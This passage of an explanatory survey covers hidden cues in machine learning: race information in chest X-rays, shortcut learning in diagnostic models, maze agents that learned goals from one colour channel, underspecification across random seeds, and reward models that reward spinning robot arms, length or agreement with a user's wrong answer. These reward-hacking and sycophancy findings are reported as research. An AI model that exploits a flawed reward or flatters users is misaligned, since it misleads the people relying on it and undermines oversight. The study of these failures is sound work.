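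The researchers filtered the pictures to find out where the information lies. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. The filter's diameter sets the boundary between them, and a larger diameter moves the boundary towards finer waves. With a low-pass filter, performance dropped sharply only when the diameter was reduced to about 10, when the pictures were already badly blurred. With a high-pass filter, performance remained high at diameters up to 100. At that diameter the pictures contained no recognisable anatomy, and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays.

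*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports AUCs for White patients when the model received only some of the waves that make up each image.

| Waves kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diameters 10 to 150 | 0.91 |
| Diameters 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| Diameters 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| Diameters 125 to 150 | 0.75 |
| All except 10 to 150 | 0.82 |

The information is also spread across the picture. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A single square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, but the middle square of the bottom row gave only 0.60. X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels still gave 0.63 to 0.66.

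The signs of race therefore differ from a typical faint pattern in CIFAR-10. People do not perceive them, yet some survive heavy blurring and shrinking. The tests used filters and noise, not changes chosen to fool the model, so they do not show whether the signs are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. A designer who worried only about non-robust features could overlook them.

### What reveals race in a scan?

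Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a cause. Later researchers have found several partial ones.

Overall brightness is one such pattern. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed the structure from 298,827 X-rays, keeping only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.77 at separating Black patients from everyone else. These counts may still reflect body build, because tissue affects how much of the image is dark.

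Differences between scanners were another possible explanation. But when Burns and colleagues used complete X-rays from a single scanner model, with the voltage and exposure held within narrow limits, the AUC was still 0.99. The make of scanner and these two settings therefore cannot be the main explanation. Staff can still position patients differently, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by William Lotter that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially.

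A network may also infer race from other characteristics it can detect. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied heart ultrasound videos, where race was much harder to predict. They chose the training patients so that race was correlated with sex or age to varying degrees. At one extreme, every White patient was male and every other patient female. As they varied the imbalance, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and at the extreme it approached the AUC for sex. A network that detects only sex can score that well only if the test patients have the same imbalance. The result therefore shows how a confounder can produce a high score, but not that one produced the scores on chest X-rays. In a separate test, patients' other illnesses alone predicted whether they were White with an AUC of 0.62, about as well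 as the videos from the same hospital did.

An automated audit from January 2026 suggests that medical devices and procedures help a classifier predict race from X-rays. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier and selected the X-rays it confidently labelled White or Asian. A system built from language and image models then described how the two groups differed. It listed details such as the position of implanted ports and breathing tubes for the White group, and mostly normal findings for the Asian group. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race.

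That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A difference between two groups of pictures need not be what the classifier used, and the system's top answer was right for only 47% of the pairs in the paper's own benchmark. The system can also report only differences that have names, so it would miss a pattern nobody has described. As of 2026, the most plausible account is that many small differences, including body build, other illnesses and how staff take the picture, add up, but no study has shown that these are enough to produce an AUC of 0.98.

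### Do diagnostic models use race?

A network's ability to recognise race from medical images shows only that the images contain information about race. It is harder to establish whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses that information.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a new last layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer's predictions reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen got an AUC of only 0.64 in a similar test. They used frontal views only, took one picture per patient, and randomly altered the training pictures, three measures that other researchers had recommended for reducing bias.

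Even a high score in this test would not show that the network uses race in its diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who could predict patients' race about as well from the features of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs as from those of diagnostic networks. The ImageNet network was not trained to recognize patients' race, so information about race can be a by-product of representing images in detail.

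Differences in error rates are closer to the question. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better at ranking the X-rays of one race group than those of another. But each model reports a finding when its score passes a threshold, and with one threshold for everybody, the rate of false alarms often differed:

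| | Models with a significant difference | Median difference per 100 X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 107 of 117 | 12 |
| The other hospital | 54 of 117 | 6 |

A model would produce this pattern if it detected race and added a fixed amount to the score of every patient in one group. Patients within the group would stay in the same order, but more of them would pass the threshold. A model that never used race would produce the same pattern if it responded to another difference between the groups, such as age or other illnesses. Lotfinia and colleagues found the pattern even when the image features came from a network with random weights, so the pattern does not require a network that has learned to detect race.

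Researchers at MIT found in 2024 that the models best at predicting demographics had the biggest gaps in performance between groups, as Everyday AI reported. But Sutariya and Petersen point out that the higher rate of missed diagnoses among Black patients tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Models probably use race to some extent in some settings, but the studies do not show how much.

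It is difficult to remove information about race from X-rays without harming diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On X-rays from a hospital not used in training, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blanking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but the AUC for diagnosis fell to 0.696. On X-rays from the hospital used in training, neither method clearly reduced the information about race.

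### Knee X-rays that "predicted" diet

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a trait that, unlike race, has no plausible link to what an X-ray shows. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts that the network predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, whether patients avoided eating refried beans.

Eating beans leaves no mark on a knee, so the network more likely detected something that goes along with diet, such as a patient's age or background, or the clinic that took the image. Hill and colleagues also produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but the maps were spurious. If the network had been predicting a real disease, a doctor might have taken a highlighted area of the knee as confirmation that the network had found a sign of it.

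Knee X-rays have also led to a useful discovery. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) describe a network that used such images to predict how much pain patients felt, and helped account for previously unexplained differences in pain between racial groups. Better-than-chance accuracy on new patients can therefore come from a real sign of disease or from a cue that has nothing to do with the knee.

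### Three kinds of cue

The intended goal of a diagnostic model is to identify disease correctly, including in patients and hospitals not in the training data. Whether a cue that radiologists cannot see serves that goal depends on what the cue indicates.

| Sign of | Does using it serve the goal? | Data that would reveal its use |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Yes, while the sign stays reliable | Independently confirmed diagnoses in patients matched for age, sex, race, hospital and scanner |
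| The patient | Sometimes for age or sex, rarely for race | Recorded patient details, and test groups in which the disease is equally common |
| The scanner or hospital | No | Pictures from new hospitals, the same patient on two machines, or pictures with the anatomy hidden |

A doctor would want a model to use a real sign of disease that people cannot see, but a model can seem to do this while relying on something else. Glocker and colleagues note that networks can predict heart attacks and similar events from photographs of the retina, and can also predict the patient's age from them. A network that predicts heart attacks might therefore be detecting early damage to blood vessels, or only the patient's age. Testing it on patients of the same age would help to distinguish the two. A real sign can also be easily lost, so a model that depends on one may fail on a blurred picture.

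Age changes the risk of many diseases, and doctors openly take it into account. If a model's prediction already relies on age estimated from the image, a doctor who then adjusts for age counts it twice. Race is more troublesome because it mostly stands in for other things, such as access to care, that vary from place to place. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the training labels contain the same mistakes, and a model can match those labels better by recognising the group. It would also score better on test labels from the same doctors. Developers would need labels from another source, such as biopsies or the patients' later outcomes.

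When groups are matched for how common a disease is, prevalence can't explain a difference in their scores, but one group being sicker than another still could. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes a further check of whether models perform less fairly when they encode a patient's characteristic more strongly. If the performance gap between groups grows as the encoding gets stronger, the model is more likely to be using that characteristic.

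**Signs of the scanner or hospital.** If most of the pneumonia images in a training set come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and for COVID-19 that did this. The rule stops working at a third hospital, and it does not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within the first.

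Hiding the anatomy can expose such a rule, because a network that still "detects" a disease with the relevant organ blanked out must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget and colleagues found strong evidence of such shortcuts for chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, they found no sign of a shortcut in the accuracy figures, but they warn that there could still be one. A network can use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, and hiding that part would remove the shortcut along with the real signs of disease.

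## Maze agents that recognised their target by one colour channel

The medical networks in the last section only return predictions, so they have learned criteria but not goals. In one well-documented case, an agent that steers a mouse through a maze in a simple computer game learned a goal that depends on something people do not perceive.

Developers train these maze agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, a program gives it a number called a reward when it succeeds, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent received a picture of the maze and earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position. After training the agent, the researchers tested it in new mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting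 those in which the only route to the gem passed through the red line.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, describe an earlier version with different objects. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it again followed colour instead of shape.

Going to the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which property mattered. The intended goal was clearer in the researchers' other experiments.

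| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is at a random position | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is at a random position | Went to the top right corner |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

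In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. But a designer would think of this fix only after noticing that "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are different goals.

### Separating the goal from the skill

An agent that fails in a new maze may have lost the ability to find its way, or it may be finding its way to the wrong place. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the agent's path, τ, is under the agent and device explanations described earlier:

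p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum is over possible goals R, and the second is over possible devices d. The weights η give the plausibility of each goal or device before anyone has watched the agent. The agent explanation is favoured if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

The researchers tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

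| Path after the goal or starting point has moved | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random, following the old route if it meets it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The second path is a case of goal misgeneralization and the third is a failure of skill. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it can identify only goals that someone has included in the sum. If those goals include "go to yellow things" but none defined by the numbers the agent receives, the calculation may attribute the agent's behaviour to yellow.

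Even a visible goal can be hard to identify. The CoinRun system had an actor, which selects moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

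### What the agents received

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the agents went for the yellow gem. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million games.

They first found a problem with the original test. The program shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The agent may often have gone to the gem because the red line was missing from its picture.

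Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that were always visible. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the missing lines could not be the whole explanation.

A digital colour picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The table shows the channel values for objects of each colour in the simplified maze.

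| Colour of the object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| White | 255 | 255 | 255 |

Human eyes also have three types of colour receptor, but people have no conscious access to the separate signals. They experience yellow as a single colour and cannot tell pure yellow light from a mixture of red and green. The agent has no yellow channel, so it receives a yellow line on a black background as identical lines in the red and green channels, either of which is enough to find the target.

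An agent that relies only on the green channel cannot see a red line on a black background, so when the choice is between that line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the two objects are equally bright in the green channel, and the agent may well go to the line because only the line has the familiar shape. An observer would conclude from the first test that the agent pursues yellow things, and from the second that it pursues lines. An agent that relies only on the red channel would ignore the green line but not the red one.

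### Red, green and blue lines

To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and here it determined both the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They ran each agent through the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded two things:

- **Skill** is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 and an agent that moves at random takes about 96.
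- **Preference** is how often the agent reaches one object before the other. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time by accident, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line while others still went to the gem, and most remained skilful. With a blue line, which has no brightness in the red and green channels that make up yellow, some agents lost much of their skill.

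The difference between the red and green tests seems to come from the background. The game draws its mazes over textures whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. Grey backgrounds, on which a yellow line shows up in all three channels, also removed the difference, though more agents lost their skill. The game's designers presumably chose the textures for variety, but the textures also influenced which goals the agents learned.

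### Does the channel predict the choice?

If each agent's choice depends on the colour channel it uses to recognise its target, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured both preferences in the agents trained on black backgrounds. About as many agents preferred the green line as the red line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. In a linear regression, agents' preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

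This is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Both tests include a red line, so an agent that avoided red lines for some other reason would fit the trend too. One agent clearly broke the pattern by preferring the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the target's shape as well as a colour.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so they expected no ambiguity about colour. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel. Although only the yellow line has the right shape, about half the agents went to the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

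The yellow line's extra brightness in the green channel may have deterred the agents. They seemed to avoid green and blue lines, since they reached a red line first more often than the 80% expected from a full preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated lines of other colours as walls.

### Different goals from different seeds

Langosco and colleagues reported that their results were consistent across random seeds. The results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's red-line test largely agree, but in their green-line test, some of the same 100 agents pursued the line and others pursued the gem. Agents can therefore behave alike in one unfamiliar situation and still have different goals.

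To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, then gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Relying on the blue channel would explain this, because a yellow line does not appear there, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Two other agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour.

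A search through thousands of results will turn up some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismiss one of their own outliers as a statistical artefact. But chance in the tests cannot easily explain the agent that preferred the white gem, because each preference comes from 1,000 mazes and so has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

If one training run in 512 produces an agent with an unusual goal, a developer who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of never seeing one. A developer who trains only one agent will usually get an ordinary one, but cannot tell from its training score whether it is ordinary.

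### Underspecification

The maze results are an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. More than one goal is consistent with the training data, and details such as the random seed can determine which one the agent learns.

A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen even when the model is exactly right. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days for which someone is infectious. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at the rate

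β − 1/D

With β = 0.5 and D = 5, the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day. With β = 0.4 and D = 10, it is also 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs, but the epidemics later diverge because an infected person infects 2.5 others on average in the first case and 4 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which two models fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

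They found the same problem in large image networks when they trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test photographs, but for 51% of photographs showing objects in less familiar settings.

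Language models varied too. The researchers produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences are. Their judgements all matched human ones about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched actual employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

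The maze experiments add that when a system acts, such differences can lead it to seek out different things.

### When training can leave a proxy in place

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when ordinary reinforcement learning can leave an agent with a proxy goal. Revealing mazes are those where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the intended goal, and α is their share of the training mazes. The total reward for one game is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, an agent that pursues only the proxy can meet this stopping condition.

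Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce such an agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later mazes, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average score falls more than 0.45 below the best possible.

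The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. In CoinRun, having 2% of the levels distinguish between the goals was enough to prevent most of the failures. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise includes a lemma only to the effect that training in an environment ambiguous between goals *may* produce goal misgeneralization.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward it earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the training program will keep producing such mazes. If training keeps the agent's highest regret close to the lowest achievable level, the agent will do nearly as well as possible in any mix of mazes the program can produce. In their experiments, existing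 methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training did, but they sometimes failed.

The remedy alone would do little for the colour-channel agents, because a program that draws only single yellow lines cannot produce a maze that distinguishes an agent using the green channel from one using the red. A designer would have to think of adding objects in other colours and decide which of them should earn a reward. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the new mazes, which is harder to ensure when the reward is learned from human judgements.

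### Agents that followed shape

Other maze agents mostly follow shape instead of colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between most of these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices predicted its preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

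Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training. It describes an object by a list of features, φ, and uses a matrix M that records how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. If all values start at zero, training on one object gives a new object φ′ this fraction of the trained object's value:

(φ′ᵀ M φ) / (φᵀ M φ)

The fitted model predicts that an agent trained to reach a red cross should value a blue cross at 63% of the red cross and a red ring at only 25%, so it should follow shape rather than colour. Agents that learned to reach one object and then another also often kept a preference for features of the first.

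It is unclear why these agents followed shape when those of Langosco and colleagues followed colour. Brown and Young attribute the preference to the type of network they used, but the mazes, objects and training details also differed. Their objects each occupied 16 by 16 pixels, whereas an object in the largest of the original mazes could be only a few coloured pixels with no clear shape. Shapes were visible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, though, so size cannot be the only reason. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results do not show how much the preferences vary between otherwise identical runs.

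### How far the maze results carry over

All of these agents are tiny compared with modern AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

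An agent can still make a mistake that people can explain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent built on a language model picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, probably because keys usually help in games. People share that association, so the result is not evidence of a goal based on a hidden cue.

The seed's effect in larger systems is also uncertain. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. This suggests that scale may reduce the differences, but models that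 agree on ordinary text can still disagree in unusual situations.

Not every training set leaves an easily reachable alternative that fits the data equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies language models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task. Changing the learning schedule for one such task did not produce a convincing case of a model that fitted the training data as well but behaved better elsewhere.

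Unlike the faint patterns in photographs, the colour-channel cue is robust in the technical sense. Making a red line as bright as a yellow one in the green channel would mean raising its green value by the full 255 steps, while the image attacks described earlier typically allow changes of about 8. Adversarial training against such small changes would therefore do little to stop an agent from relying on one channel. The cue is also easy to show to people by displaying each channel as a separate grey picture.

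People do not perceive yellow as two separate signals, either of which can define the agent's goal. A designer who thinks in terms of colour and shape would consider "reach yellow things" and "reach lines", but probably not "reach whatever is bright in the green channel". Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that this may matter only in toy problems, because real-world images rarely contain colours that appear in just one or two channels.

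## Rewards learned from human preferences

The maze agents got their reward from a program that checked whether they had reached the target. Nobody can write such a program for a task like giving helpful answers. Instead, developers ask human raters to compare pairs of behaviours, train a network called a reward model to predict which one the raters will choose, and use its output as the reward in reinforcement learning. The maze agents learned unintended goals even though their reward was correct, whereas a reward model can also make the reward itself wrong, because it may have learned a cue that the raters never considered.

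### Fitting a reward to choices

The usual method assumes that each behaviour has a hidden score, r, and that raters usually choose the behaviour with the higher one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses behaviour A over behaviour B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

If the behaviours are video clips of a robot, r(A) is the sum of the rewards at each moment of clip A. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

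Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise

−Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

summed over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a single score means nothing on its own.

The loss depends on the behaviours and the raters' choices, but not on their reasons. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) says that the labels indicate which response people preferred "but not why". A cue that raters never considered can therefore lower the loss if it swayed them without their realising it, as a confident tone might, or if it had no effect on them but tends to accompany something they cared about.

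### Two rewards that fit every comparison

Suppose raters watch clips of a robot arm wiping a table and care only about how many stains it removes. A motor inside the arm's casing, which they cannot see, happens to turn faster in the clips where the arm removes more stains. The reward model receives both the number of stains removed and the motor's speed.

| Clip | Stains removed | Motor speed |
|---|---|---|
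| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D (not in the training data) | 0 | 5 |

One possible reward is the number of stains removed, and another is the motor speed. Both predict that raters will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. They have the same loss, so both belong to the consistent set. In clip D, the arm spins in the air and removes no stains. The stain reward gives D a 5% chance of being chosen over A, while the speed reward gives it 88%.

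Even a small weight on the cue can make the reward favour the wrong behaviour. The reward 0.9 × stains + 0.1 × speed also fits every comparison, and it ranks D below all the other clips. But if the motor can turn at a speed of 31, an arm that removes no stains scores 3.1, more than clip A's 3. A system trained to maximise this reward has an incentive to find that behaviour.

If two clips looked the same but differed in motor speed, raters would call them equally good, and the model would fit those ties best by ignoring motor speed. As with the maze agents, though, a developer would have to suspect that motor speed was a cue before collecting such pairs.

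### Robots that scored well and behaved badly

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how often learning rewards from preferences goes wrong in simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The other two main tasks are feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

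The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert controller's actions with random ones to get clips of varying quality. A program then compared every pair of clips using the true reward, so the labels involved no human raters and contained no errors. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, trained a new controller on the learned reward, and measured how often it succeeded.

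| Task | Comparisons | New choices predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

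More data helped the feeding robot considerably and the other two very little. Poor reinforcement learning cannot explain the failures, because the bad controllers scored higher than the good ones on the learned rewards. In Reacher, for example, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the bad controller and 3.4 for the good one.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training clips, faster rotation was associated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model put a small positive weight on speed. The clips contained little fast spinning, but the new controller could get a large reward by spinning the arm much faster, as in the motor example.

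The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth, then past it to behind the head. In most training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

### Distractors, model size and missing information

Tien and colleagues call an input a distractor if it has no effect on the true reward. Reacher's distractors included the angles and speeds of its joints, and the arm's performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed more of them. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned the wrong function of an input that the true reward does use, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

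Larger reward models did not reliably help either. With the most data, the feeding robot improved steadily as its reward model grew, but Reacher improved at first and then did worse than with the smallest model. In one comparison, a larger model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training clips (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), so a developer who checked only those clips would have chosen it. But it was further from the true reward on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced (0.707 against 0.598).

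The opposite problem arises when the labels depend on something the reward model does not receive. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4.0% of the time when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

These experiments show that a reward model can predict choices very well and still be a bad thing to maximise. They are weaker evidence about cues that people cannot perceive, since anyone could see the arm spinning. A developer could show raters the new behaviour, collect more comparisons and retrain the reward model. Tien and colleagues suggest that repeating this process may relieve some of the problems. The process depends on raters being able to see what is wrong.

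### What reward models for text respond to

Developers usually make a reward model for a chatbot by taking an existing language model and training it to output a single score for each answer. Many of the cues these models respond to are easy to notice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking, and found four such cues:

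- **Length.** The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, marked down correct answers for being long.
- **Hedging.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions the models could otherwise get right, they favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested between 24% and 63% of the time.
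- **Position.** Where the correct option appeared in a list affected how often the models picked it.

These cues can affect raters too, but reward models and people often disagree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one of these cues at a time and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. But longer answers sometimes contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that some of the link between length and reward is therefore legitimate. It also finds that correcting for one cue can redirect training towards others.

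The comparisons also leave some of a reward model's values undetermined. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, starting from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

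To rule out other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between words about relationships and words about achievement narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Shrinking it further took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. People can easily tell "Love" from "Freedom", but they could not have predicted from reading the comparisons which of the two a reward model would end up favouring.

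### Cues that people cannot easily notice

A rater who ignores length can still check it once someone mentions it. No rater can tell by reading how probable a particular language model would find a piece of text. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to that property. For each of ten language models, they calculated

Δs(text) = s(text) − median of s(text) under the other nine models

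where s is the logarithm of the text's probability under the model, divided by the text's length in bytes. A high value means that the text is unusually typical of that model. They then compared Δs with the rewards for 4,800 answers.

The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. These larger correlations correspond to roughly 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. Answer quality could explain part of this, because the answers came from 24 language models of differing ability, and good answers may be more typical of some models than of others.

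Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, found a similar cue in data with human labels. Raters watched video clips and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions shown. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different systems. A simple classifier could tell from the wording which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

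Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices using only the length of each description and the name of the system that wrote it. It scored 65.8 on a measure of accuracy where random guessing gives about 50, nearly as high as the 66.8 scored by a judge with seven billion weights that received the video, sound and text. When raters rejected the description from the system that usually won, trained judges still picked it in 63–80% of cases.

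This is the closest natural example of a reward cue hidden from raters, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. A system that describes emotions well should win more often, so its name will predict the raters' choices even if they judged every description on its merits. Judges that had never trained on these labels showed a similar preference, so they cannot have learned it from the labels. A careful reader might also learn to recognise each system's habits.

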